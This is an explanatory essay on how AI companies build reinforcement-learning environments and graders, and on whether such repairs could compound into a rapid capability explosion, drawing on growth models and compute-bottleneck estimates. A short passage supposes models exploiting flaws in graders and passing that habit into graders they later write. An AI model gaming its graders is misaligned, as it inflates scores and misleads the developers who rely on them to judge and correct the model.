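# Can reinforcement learning in hand-built environments produce a rapid capability explosion?

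## How models learn from hand-built environments

AI companies improve their models partly by finding a task that a model fails, building a simulated workplace where it can practise that task, and training it there until it stops failing. The question is whether these improvements can help produce one another and set off a capability explosion, in which gains in AI ability make further gains come faster and faster, or whether they only add up one at a time.

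A large language model begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the network over an enormous body of text, compares its prediction for each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, a model with 501 billion weights, was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. A pretrained model has wide knowledge and can plausibly continue almost any document. But web pages mostly record finished work, and seldom the hours of commands, mistakes and corrections behind it.

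Companies supply that missing practice through reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes many attempts at a task, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In RL with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known answer, rather than a person's opinion. RL is much older than language models. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of the systems that mastered chess and Go. For language models, the turning point came in 2024 with o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

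Kourabi and Patel (2026) observe in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that pretraining could draw on the whole internet, whereas people have to build most RL tasks from scratch.

Much of what outsiders know about how these environments are built comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups, young AI labs and leading developers, and published the results through the research group Epoch AI in January 2026. The interviewees spoke anonymously and many sell environments, so their account is better evidence of how the industry works than of how well its products work. They use "environment" to mean the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what each action does (files, software, the state of a simulated application). A task is one instruction inside an environment plus a grader, the program or judging model that scores each attempt.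 A rollout is one complete attempt. A single imitation of Excel can hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one, because setting up a repository takes little work.

### One task from start to finish

In an invented but typical case, a user reported two years ago that an open-source calendar library rejected 29 February as an invalid date, and a maintainer fixed the fault and added a test. Reflection AI had software agents turn past fixes like this into environments. The agents returned the code to its state just before the fix, worked out which other software it needed, and wrote a verifier, a program that checks the result. The finished package contains a problem statement, a runnable snapshot of the repository, the reference fix and the verifier.

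The package must then pass several checks. The verifier must fail on the broken code and succeed once the reference fix is applied, and whatever worked before must still work. Reflection AI also used two model-based judges to review each task. One looked for requirements that are enforced by the tests but missing from the problem statement. For example, a good repair can fail if a hidden test requires a particular error message for 30 February. The other looked for tests that are too weak, such as one that tries only 29 February 2024 and would pass a program with that date hard-coded. The company also removed the repository's later history because it contains the answer.

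The model then receives the problem statement and a set of tools. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding models, describes tools that let the model read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the code and the web. One rollout might open the date parser, reproduce the error, find the faulty leap-year rule, change two lines and rerun the tests. Another might edit the wrong function and stop. Across Beam's training run, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% of rollouts took more than an hour.

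When the rollout ends, the grader applies the model's changes to a clean copy of the repository and runs the hidden tests there. It returns only a 1 or a 0, sometimes with a deduction for length.

So thin a signal needs something to stand against. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The model attempts the same task several times, and each score counts only in relation to the others:

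advantage = (score of this rollout − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If two rollouts out of eight fix the date parser, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the successful rollouts more probable and those of the failures less probable. Companies vary this calculation. Cursor, for example, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so magnifies trivial differences when every rollout in a group is equally correct.

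The method assigns credit crudely. Cursor applies the final score to every token in a rollout, so a pointless command in a successful attempt is reinforced as strongly as the line that fixed the bug. The difference between them emerges only over many attempts, which is one reason training uses so many rollouts. Beam's run generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks from a pool of nearly one million tasks, or about a hundred attempts per task if training drew on the pool evenly.

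### Why difficulty has to match the model

Suppose all eight attempts at the date parser fail. Every score equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the weights do not change. The same happens if all eight succeed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such tasks "zero-variance prompts". When the grader gives no partial marks, eight failures don't show which attempt was closest to succeeding, and the computing time spent on them is wasted.

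The model therefore needs enough attempts at a hard task to succeed at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a pass rate of 2%, a group of 64 rollouts all fail with probability 0.98^64, or about 0.27, so the chance of at least one success is 73%. With a pass rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 6%, and the model learns nothing from about 15 in 16 groups. Doubling the group to 128 rollouts raises the chance to 92% at the 2% pass rate and 12% at the 0.1% pass rate, but takes twice the compute.

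*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) approaches the same problem from the side of cost, with a formula for the average number of attempts it takes to see both a success and a failure: 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1. Some values of both quantities:

| Pass rate per attempt | Chance that 64 rollouts include both a success and a failure | Average number of rollouts until both have occurred |
|---|---|---|
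| 0.1% | 6% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 73% | 50 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 3 |
| 70% | nearly 100% | 4 |
| 98% | 73% | 50 |
| 99.9% | 6% | 1,000 |

Training on a task the model has mastered is as wasteful as training on one far beyond it. Builders' rules of thumb fit the arithmetic fairly well. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data company Mercor, sets a stricter standard in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Ideally, he says, the model fails on a single try but succeeds once or twice in 16, which implies a pass rate of roughly 6–12%. A pass rate of exactly zero also suggests that the task may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer.

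One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Groups at that level still contain plenty of failures to learn from, as the table shows, so the interviewee's judgement is that the computing time would be more useful on a harder task.

Training systems now automate much of this sorting. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of fully solved tasks grew during training, leaving fewer useful tasks in each batch. Its recipe therefore keeps sampling until every task in the batch has at least one success and one failure. A variant described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) discards solved tasks but keeps those the model always fails, because an improved model may solve some of them later. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) makes the selection before generating the tasks. It first measures the model's pass rate on a seed task. To rank possible versions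 of that task, it assumes that a harder one would lower the pass rate by 25 percentage points and an easier one would raise it by as much. It then generates the versions that should land closest to the target rate.

A pool of tasks becomes less useful for training as the model learns to solve them. At the start of Beam's run, the model reliably solved about 10% of its competitive-programming problems, and by the end it solved about 70%. Reflection AI brought in a harder set of software-engineering tasks when the run was 83% complete.

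It also means that RL can take a model from easier tasks to harder ones. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a mixture in which the model passes some tasks 30% of the time, some 5% and some never. Training on the easier tasks enables the model to pass some that it used to fail every time, and it can then learn from those. This is compounding on a small scale, since each gain makes the next one possible, but it continues only as long as someone has built tasks at the next level of difficulty.

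Researchers disagree about how much of the climb is new ability. Several groups have argued that RL mostly makes a model more consistent at things it could already do with luck, since the algorithm can reinforce only what the model already does occasionally. On that view, the average score should rise while the best result out of many attempts stays flat. Cursor measured both on tasks held out of training and found that both rose. This counts against the strong form of the sceptical view, but RL could also have made existing solutions common enough to show up when they were previously too rare to appear in a limited number of attempts, which would look the same from outside as new ability.

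### The repair cycle in practice

Fixing a weakness in a model starts with someone noticing a failure, sometimes through a deliberate test. The data company Turing built an environment called Calendar Gym, in which an agent schedules meetings with only a partial view of other people's calendars. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions named each calendar by its identifier, and about 40% of the time when the same instructions described the calendars in ordinary language. The agents could operate the calendar software but often could not work out which calendar a person meant, so a builder who knows this can write tasks that train that skill.

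Cursor makes its internal benchmark from its own engineers' working sessions. In one example, an engineer asks in a few lines for a fix to a job that reports failure although its second and third attempts succeeded. The logs are full of irrelevant warnings, and the cause is a build tool that mistranslates a single keyword. The median problem in this benchmark takes 390 characters to describe and 181 changed lines to solve, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two widely used public benchmarks. A model could easily score well on the public benchmarks and still fail on this one. Cursor's researchers also watch the model during training. When they saw it leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or doing everything through the terminal instead of using its other tools, they could add rewards to correct the habit.

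Failures are hard to diagnose because a broken task looks much like an incapable model. Reflection AI's team started with several million tasks and found websites that the model's search tool could not open, memory limits set too tight, and questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. After each round of experiments, the team reviewed the rollouts to decide whether the model or the task had caused the failures, and removed or repaired the bad tasks.

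Several kinds of company build these environments. AI companies build some in-house, which keeps their training priorities confidential and, for environments about AI research, uses expertise they already have. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". Specialist startups build others. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 of these startups at the start of 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Companies such as Surge, Handshake and Mercor, which used to provide mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. Their main advantage is that they can staff a large project faster than a lab could hire for it. Makers of office and scientific software probably help as well, through partnerships whose details are mostly private.

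Reflection AI bought tasks from vendors, took others from open collections and generated its own. It concluded that the open tasks helped early on but needed heavy filtering for a strong model, and that the vendors' tasks were good but expensive. Only its own pipelines, in which models did much of the writing and checking, met its needs for quality, difficulty and scale together. In late 2026, "hand-built" therefore often means that people designed and supervised the pipeline that produced the tasks, rather than wrote each task.

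AI companies have also become choosier about the data they buy. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, describes data suppliers moving from labelling to tasks, environments and verifiers. It also describes AI companies running comparisons with and without the purchased data and blacklisting suppliers whose material is poor.

Environments first covered the subjects that are easiest to check, then spread to others. A mathematics environment needs little more than a problem and an answer. Code comes with tests, and public repositories contain a vast number of past fixes, but most of them are unusable. Kourabi and Patel describe one automated pipeline, SWE-rebench, that began with 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 valid tasks. Another, SWE-smith, avoids the shortage by planting bugs in working programs. Environments for web research came next, with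 a search engine as the only tool, followed during 2025 by copies of websites and workplace applications such as Slack and Salesforce.

Environments for office work take more work to build. In the talk published by Sequoia Capital, Foody describes a legal environment. Lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on a real case and outline the messages, emails and files that would go with it. Models help fill in the documents, engineers load them into a copy of Google Workspace, and the lawyers write questions, such as what a tanker company's maximum liability would be under a particular statute. The lawyers also write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Before training, Mercor scores about ten sample rollouts with the rubric and has reviewers check that the scores reflect what the lawyers intended.

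Reflection AI graded reports, spreadsheets and presentations in a similar way. A judging model opened the files, checked the calculations and marked each criterion separately. Work with a weighted total above a set threshold earned a 1. This reward is as simple as the one for the date parser, but assigning it takes far more judgement and leaves more room for error.

Foody also gives figures for one repair. Training on 1,800 such professional tasks raised the score of GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, from 4.7% to 26.6% in corporate law on Mercor's own benchmark. These figures come from a seller, and even if they are accurate, the model still fails nearly three times in four. So "training until the failures stop" can take several rounds, or end well before the model masters the work.

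By late 2026, hand-built environments included routine office work. Plato, a San Francisco startup, pays professionals to recreate their own jobs in customer support, finance, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Its graders check both an agent's result and how the agent reached it, including whether it followed the rules.

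Foody says that companies mostly do not yet train agents on work that takes more than ten hours, but he expects tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours to come next. He also wants the environments to include simulated colleagues. By his informal polling, 60 or 70% of people's tasks involve dealing with others, while perhaps 1% of tests for AI models do.

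## When many small repairs would add up to an explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the argument for an explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), decades before the training environments existed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that people would not need to invent anything more.

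The conclusion needs a premise that Good did not supply. Suppose each machine designs a better successor, but the improvement halves every time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The machines would keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires a gain in intelligence to produce a large enough gain in the ability to design the next machine. The philosopher David Chalmers stated a premise of this kind in 2010 as the "proportionality thesis". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes it alongside many rival formulations.

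Good's machines design whole successors, whereas a repair only removes one weakness, but his argument can apply even if no single program rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through people, AI agents, automatic graders and hardware, and adds that improving one component need not improve the system's general research ability. Under the test in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a system must help to build a successor that is better at making improvements, so that the next gain takes less effort or the same effort produces a bigger gain. Each later system must then do the same for the one after it. For repairs, the test is whether a model that has just learned to reconcile invoices reduces the effort needed to build the next environment, and whether the model after it does too.

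### Adding up, compounding and accelerating

Suppose a company completes ten repairs a month, and each one teaches its model one more kind of office task. The company would have made 120 repairs after a year and 240 after two. Customers would notice the difference, but the repairs would accumulate linearly because earlier ones don't speed up later ones.

Now suppose the company doubles its staff of environment builders every year. The number of repairs per year doubles too, and a chart of the model's skills curves smoothly upward. This growth is exponential even though no repair has helped with any other. It comes from hiring and stops when the hiring stops, so neither fast progress nor a smooth curve is evidence of an explosion.

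To separate the two causes, economists ask what would happen if the outside inputs stayed fixed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call progress a "self-sustaining acceleration" if its growth rate would keep rising with no increase in human labour or computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is a useful mathematical idea but physically impossible. A capability explosion in the ordinary sense lies between the two, as an acceleration strong and long enough to fit years of earlier progress into months.

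Much of the disagreement here comes from different definitions of "recursive self-improvement". In a 2026 research note for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors point out that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to its successors, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or full autonomy. Recursive self-improvement is already happening under the first definition.

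The standard growth model makes the distinction exact:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^l

A is the quality of the software. Researchers usually measure it by the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so halving the compute needed doubles A. R is research effort. The exponent *l* gives the returns to effort. If *l* is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 41%, because they interfere with one another's work. The exponent *b* is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace the equation to the economist Charles Jones, who devised it in 1995 to describe productivity across a whole economy.

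Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−b) × R^l. With a fixed number of researchers and a positive *b*, the rate falls as A rises, so a company has to keep hiring to hold it steady. If AI does the research, each doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate A^(l−b), which increases with A only if *l* is larger than *b* (*l/b* > 1).

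The table shows how long each doubling of A would take if the first took 12 months and *b* were 0.5. The first row shows linear accumulation for comparison.

| Kind of growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| *l/b* = 0.5, slowing | 12 months | 14 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
| *l/b* = 1, steady exponential | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
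| *l/b* = 1.5, accelerating | 12 months | 10 | 8.5 | 7 | 6 |

In the last row, the intervals shrink so quickly that any number of doublings, including the first, would fit into a little over six years, though some physical limit would stop them before then. Ideas still get harder to find in that row, because *b* is positive. *From Grind to Grasp* notes that each improvement can take more work than the last while progress still speeds up in calendar time, provided the capacity for work grows faster than the difficulty.

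### Estimates of the ratio

When growth is steady, *l/b* equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R, so it can in principle be measured. Cunningham and colleagues use one estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and others that leading labs' staff and experimental computing power also roughly triple. These estimates give a ratio of about 1, which is the threshold.

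The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The same paper lists two other estimates of yearly efficiency gains, 3.5-fold and tenfold, which cover the whole training process rather than pretraining alone. If research effort still triples, those estimates would give ratios of about 1.1 and 2.1.

Erdil and colleagues explain why better statistics alone will not settle the matter. A study of the chess program Stockfish, for instance, could count only the few people working on the best engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count grows much faster, which makes the returns to research effort look lower. Counting only people also leaves out the extra computing power they used. Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of research input predicted progress significantly better than assuming research effort made no difference.

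Their results across several kinds of software are mixed but leave a ratio above 1 possible, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025) in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reached a similar conclusion in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models put a lot of probability above 1, but the ranges also include values below 1, and they say the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. These papers are less independent than they look, because Ho and Whitfill each worked on more than one of them.

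Researchers at Forethought have gone furthest in turning such numbers into forecasts. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that fully automating AI research could set off an explosion through software alone, although they too estimated that ideas get harder to find. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They made the demanding assumption that AI could already replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The second estimate is lower because they expect many such explosions to fizzle out after a few years' worth of gains.

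### Whether scarce compute caps the effect

The growth model treats research effort as one quantity, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If AI multiplies the ideas while the number of chips stays the same, the extra ideas may have to wait to be tested.

Whitfill and Wu split research effort into cognitive labour and research compute, and ask how easily one can replace the other. If replacement is easy, a lab short of chips can compensate with more cognitive labour, such as designing better small experiments, and an explosion still requires *l/b* to exceed 1. If replacement is hard, compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth can then accelerate only if *b* is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced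 an explosion without AI. In an intermediate case, compute makes up a constant share of research effort. If that share is half, an explosion requires *l/b* to exceed 2.

Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily compute and labour can replace each other from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. They measured this as an elasticity of substitution, where a value above 1 means that the two replace each other readily and 0 means that they cannot replace each other at all. Using raw compute, they got 2.58. But the largest models grew so much over the decade that an experiment at close to full scale became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both estimates use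 the same 27 observations, so the result depends on how compute is measured.

The data are not good enough to show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that fraction to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error of the same factor for every company and year would cancel out, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier-experiments estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction changed over the decade.

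Compute is also fixed only in the short run. A better model earns more revenue, which its developer can spend on chips, data and environments to improve the next model. The revenue from repairs can therefore fund further repairs, even if people do all the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to run more slowly than the loop through research, and they note that investors, rather than customers, still pay for much of the labs' spending.

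### The share of work that people still do

Consider an invented repair that takes 100 hours of skilled work: 20 to find and diagnose the failure, 50 to build the tasks, 20 to check the graders and 10 to decide whether the trained model is good enough to release. If AI takes over the building at no cost or delay, 50 hours remain, and the same staff can complete twice as many repairs. If it also takes over the diagnosis and the grader checks, only 10 hours remain, and they can complete ten times as many. In general,

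maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the work that people still do)

At 99% automation, the speed-up is at most 100-fold. Actual speed-ups are lower because AI work takes some time. If an AI system does in one hour what used to take a person ten, automating 90% of a 100-hour repair leaves 10 hours of human work and 9 of machine work, so the speed-up is 5.3-fold rather than the limit of 10.

The same arithmetic applies to any step that does not get faster, including training. Reflection AI's main training run for Beam took four weeks. If people had spent eight weeks preparing for such a run and AI cut that to zero, the full cycle would shrink from twelve weeks to four, only a threefold speedup.

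A tenfold speed-up would be an enormous commercial advantage, but it would be a one-time gain. Repairs would accumulate ten times as fast as before, and if the human share stayed at 10%, they would go no faster the following year. For progress to keep accelerating, the human share has to keep shrinking, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, which doubles the maximum speed-up each time.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a growth model. In the model, only people can do some research tasks, and the share of these tasks shrinks by a fixed percentage for every 1% rise in the level of technology. If that percentage is 1, doubling the level of technology roughly halves the human share, but if it is 0.5, the same doubling cuts the share by only about 29%. The model leaves out limits on experimental compute, so it addresses only whether machine thought can replace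 human thought. In 2026 work on AI and growth that Cunningham quotes, Charles Jones is more cautious about the economy as a whole. He concludes that growth accelerates but that "weak links" hold it back until machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

### The direct route

The direct route to an explosion runs through the repairs themselves. Its conditions follow from a simple identity:

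monthly growth = (hours of repair work available ÷ hours per repair) × general gain per repair

Suppose a company has 1,000 hours of repair work available each month, each repair takes 100 hours, and each makes the model 0.5% better at work in general, including building environments. The company completes ten repairs a month, so the model improves by 5% a month. Later, the model is twice as good, and AI does enough of the repair work to double the available hours to 2,000. If a repair now takes 150 hours because the remaining failures are harder, the company completes about 13 a month and monthly growth rises to 6.7%. If a repair takes 300 hours, the company completes fewer than 7 and growth falls to 3.3%, despite the doubling of available hours.

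The last term, the general gain, depends on how much each repair improves tasks other than the one it targets. If each repair improves only its target task, the general gain is close to zero and the company is back to accumulating improvements linearly. For the feedback loop to close, repairs must also improve the skill of making further repairs. The result is a general explosion only if they improve most other skills as well.

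The scores have to be trustworthy too. If 30% of the apparent gain comes from exploiting flaws in graders, the 6.7% in the example becomes 4.7%, less than the company started with. The damage could also spread to the next set of graders, since a model that has learned to satisfy bad graders may write them.

Finally, AI has to do the repairs, and a growing share of them. Otherwise the available hours grow only with hiring.

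A weakness in one of these conditions weakens the whole loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the strengths of its links. A link's strength is the percentage change in one quantity when the quantity before it changes by 1%. Three links of strength 0.8 give a loop strength of only 0.51. An unusually strong link can compensate for a weak one, but not for one close to zero.

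### The research route

Repairs could also produce an explosion without transferring widely. A company might build environments for AI research itself, with tasks such as speeding up training code or reaching a given accuracy with less compute, and train its model until it is very good at them. The model might still be mediocre at law, but if it discovers better training methods, the company can use them to improve every later model at everything, including law.

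This route requires three things instead of wide transfer. The model has to do most of the research job, including the parts that a grader can't score, because otherwise the work left to humans limits progress again. The returns to research have to be high enough despite scarce compute. And the discoveries have to improve models broadly. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce economic value. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop, so research efficiency could accelerate sharply while most practical abilities lag behind, for example because good training data for them is scarce. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system might discover something that quickly spreads the gains, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

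Even a real acceleration can stop early, in what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that process's compute by 90% reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Eliminating that compute entirely reduces the total to 50, so the overall gain can never exceed a factor of two. Some components also have little room to improve. If a kernel, the low-level code that carries out calculations on a chip, already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, it can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with components that take few resources to test, which are also the easiest to turn into environments.

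They also attempt a calibration using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Doubling effective training compute has gone with a gain of about 4.5 points across past models. If *l/b* is 1, acceleration becomes self-sustaining when each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. To estimate the actual gain, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. That works out to about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

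I would be a mistake to put much weight on either number.

The fourfold speed-up is the engineers' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. But the 9% figure is an average over a period in which the benefit was growing. If the speed-up went from twofold to fourfold over the last four points alone, the recent figure would be about 17%, above the threshold. The threshold also falls to about 7% if algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold and research effort still triples. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining but appears to be strengthening. In the note for METR, two of them write that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

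### Are better environments already part of the trend?

In September 2025 many people held a more modest view than Good's. They believed that companies had scaled up RL with poor environments, and that capabilities would jump once they obtained good ones. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains why he doubts this in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025).

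Greenblatt mainly argues that better environments were already "priced in" to the trend in AI progress. Companies had been improving them throughout late 2024 and 2025, which probably produced a substantial part of the progress in that period. A steady trend consists of many hard-won advances, several of which look to insiders like the one that will break it. Progress would have slowed without these advances, so the next improvement in environments is needed to maintain the trend, and a lack of promising ideas would be a reason to expect a slowdown. Greenblatt counts only about two advances in the previous 20 years that broke the trend by a large margin: deep learning at scale and perhaps generative pretraining.

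One objection is that companies had only just begun to take environment quality seriously, so the benefits were still to come. Greenblatt answers that the extra effort has to come from other projects that were probably almost as valuable. Companies shift their priorities all the time, and the trend already includes the results of those shifts. Progress would jump above the trend only if environments were a much better use of resources than the alternatives. Greenblatt saw little public evidence of that, but agreed that companies could justify spending far more on each environment.

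Another objection is that companies were botching their largest training runs and would improve suddenly once they fixed the problems. Greenblatt replies that even a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress. A company that lost more than a factor of four to such problems could train at a quarter of the scale until it had fixed them.

The hardest objection to this argument is that models might begin to build good environments themselves. Greenblatt accepted that this could make progress faster than exponential, but expected the effect to grow gradually rather than start suddenly at a threshold. One reader replied that Greenblatt expects substantial gains from automating environment construction but gives them little weight in the essay's forecast, even though they could plausibly lead to recursive self-improvement. Another asked how confident Greenblatt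 was that models were many years from building demanding environments on their own.

The readers have a point. The argument works well against a one-off jump from better purchasing, because the trend already includes such improvements. It works less well against feedback, which depends on an input that barely existed when the trend was measured. That input has since grown quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as evidence for acceleration. They also suggest that post-training data, which includes environments, may be easier to expand and automate than the filtering of pretraining text, which they regard as a one-time gain. This evidence weakens the case for extending the trend from 2025, though it doesn't show that an explosion has begun.

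### Capability has no natural unit

Whether growth is explosive depends on the scale used to measure it, and capability has no natural scale. If four successive models can complete tasks of one, two, four and eight hours, each gain is twice the last when measured in hours, but all the gains are equal when measured in doublings. The data don't determine which scale measures the true amount of ability.

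The Epoch index ranks models sensibly, but the size of a point depends on assumptions about how ability translates into benchmark scores. If testers add many hard math and coding problems just as models improve at those subjects, the index can start rising faster even if progress elsewhere has not sped up. Both the index and time horizons did start rising faster in 2024, and some of that acceleration could have come from the tests.

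The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in software efficiency partly avoids this problem because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, stretching the capability scale changes two links in the loop by amounts that cancel out. Efficiency also has a meaningful unit, the compute needed to reach a fixed result. By their figures, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But the rate of improvement varies with training scale. One study they cite found pretraining efficiency improving 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones.

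Davidson and Houlden measure an explosion in years of progress at recent rates, which avoids naming a unit of capability. Using this measure still requires deciding what the recent rate would have produced. If time horizons have just grown from four hours to eight in six months, three more years at the same pace could mean adding four hours every six months, which gives 32 hours, or doubling every six months, which gives 512 hours.

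## Whether training on one task improves others

The direct route works only if a repair also improves the model's performance on tasks it wasn't trained on. A higher benchmark score is weak evidence of this, because scores can rise for at least three reasons.

Suppose a company trains a model in environments for reconciling invoices, and the model's score on a payroll test rises from 30% to 50%. The gain could be transfer, meaning that the model learned a skill from the invoices that payroll also requires, such as checking a total against a second document. It could be coverage, meaning that another team added payroll environments to the same training run, so the model practised more or less what the test measures. Or it could be what researchers call elicitation, meaning that the pretrained model already knew how to do payroll but made careless mistakes or put its answers in a format that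 the grader rejected, and RL on almost any task would have fixed both problems.

The difference between transfer, coverage and elicitation matters a great deal for an explosion, though customers have little reason to care which they are paying for. Transfer raises the general gain per repair. Coverage barely does, since each new skill needs new environments, although a rich company could cover many skills this way. Elicitation can produce large gains from few environments, so it is easy to mistake for transfer, but the gains stop once the model reliably does everything that pretraining made possible.

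### Patel's dilemma

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (a different Patel from the co-author of *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*) argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that the environment business itself is a sign that general AI is not close. The argument has five steps:

1. AI companies pay for environments that teach particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel.
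2. People don't have to rehearse every program they might ever use, because they learn on the job.
3. Models will either soon learn on the job too, or they won't.
4. If they will, teaching them skills one by one beforehand is pointless.
5. If they won't, general AI is not near, because most jobs depend on skills that nobody can teach in advance.

Patel supports the last step with a conversation at a dinner. A biologist said she had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides would be useless for the next small task, and people do a hundred such tasks a day without anyone building a pipeline for each.

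The fourth step is the weakest. Even if a model could learn Excel on the job, it would be wasteful for every copy to learn it again at every company. Patel accepts this for common tools, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one firm. His later Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, contains a better reason to reject the step. He writes that RL in environments produces an agent competent enough to do real work, and that only then can the agent start learning from experience. On that view, the environments prepare an agent to learn on the job rather than replace that learning.

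The third step treats a matter of degree as a choice between two options. A model that learns a little from its work and still benefits from practice beforehand fits neither option. Patel himself expects on-the-job learning to arrive gradually, with partial versions within a year and human-level learning perhaps five to ten years later.

Others deny that models need to learn in Patel's sense. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, did so in reply to an earlier essay in which Patel complained that models don't improve with use as an employee does. Lambert thinks a model could get the same benefit by reading. He says hardly anyone has given a model all the documents, messages and past results that an employee absorbs, and that with enough of them in its context (the text it can take into account at once), the result would be indistinguishable from continual learning. Patel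 objects that this doesn't scale. By his figures, the open model Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token it reads, so a million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes for a single user. What the model works out in one session also doesn't improve its weights for the next.

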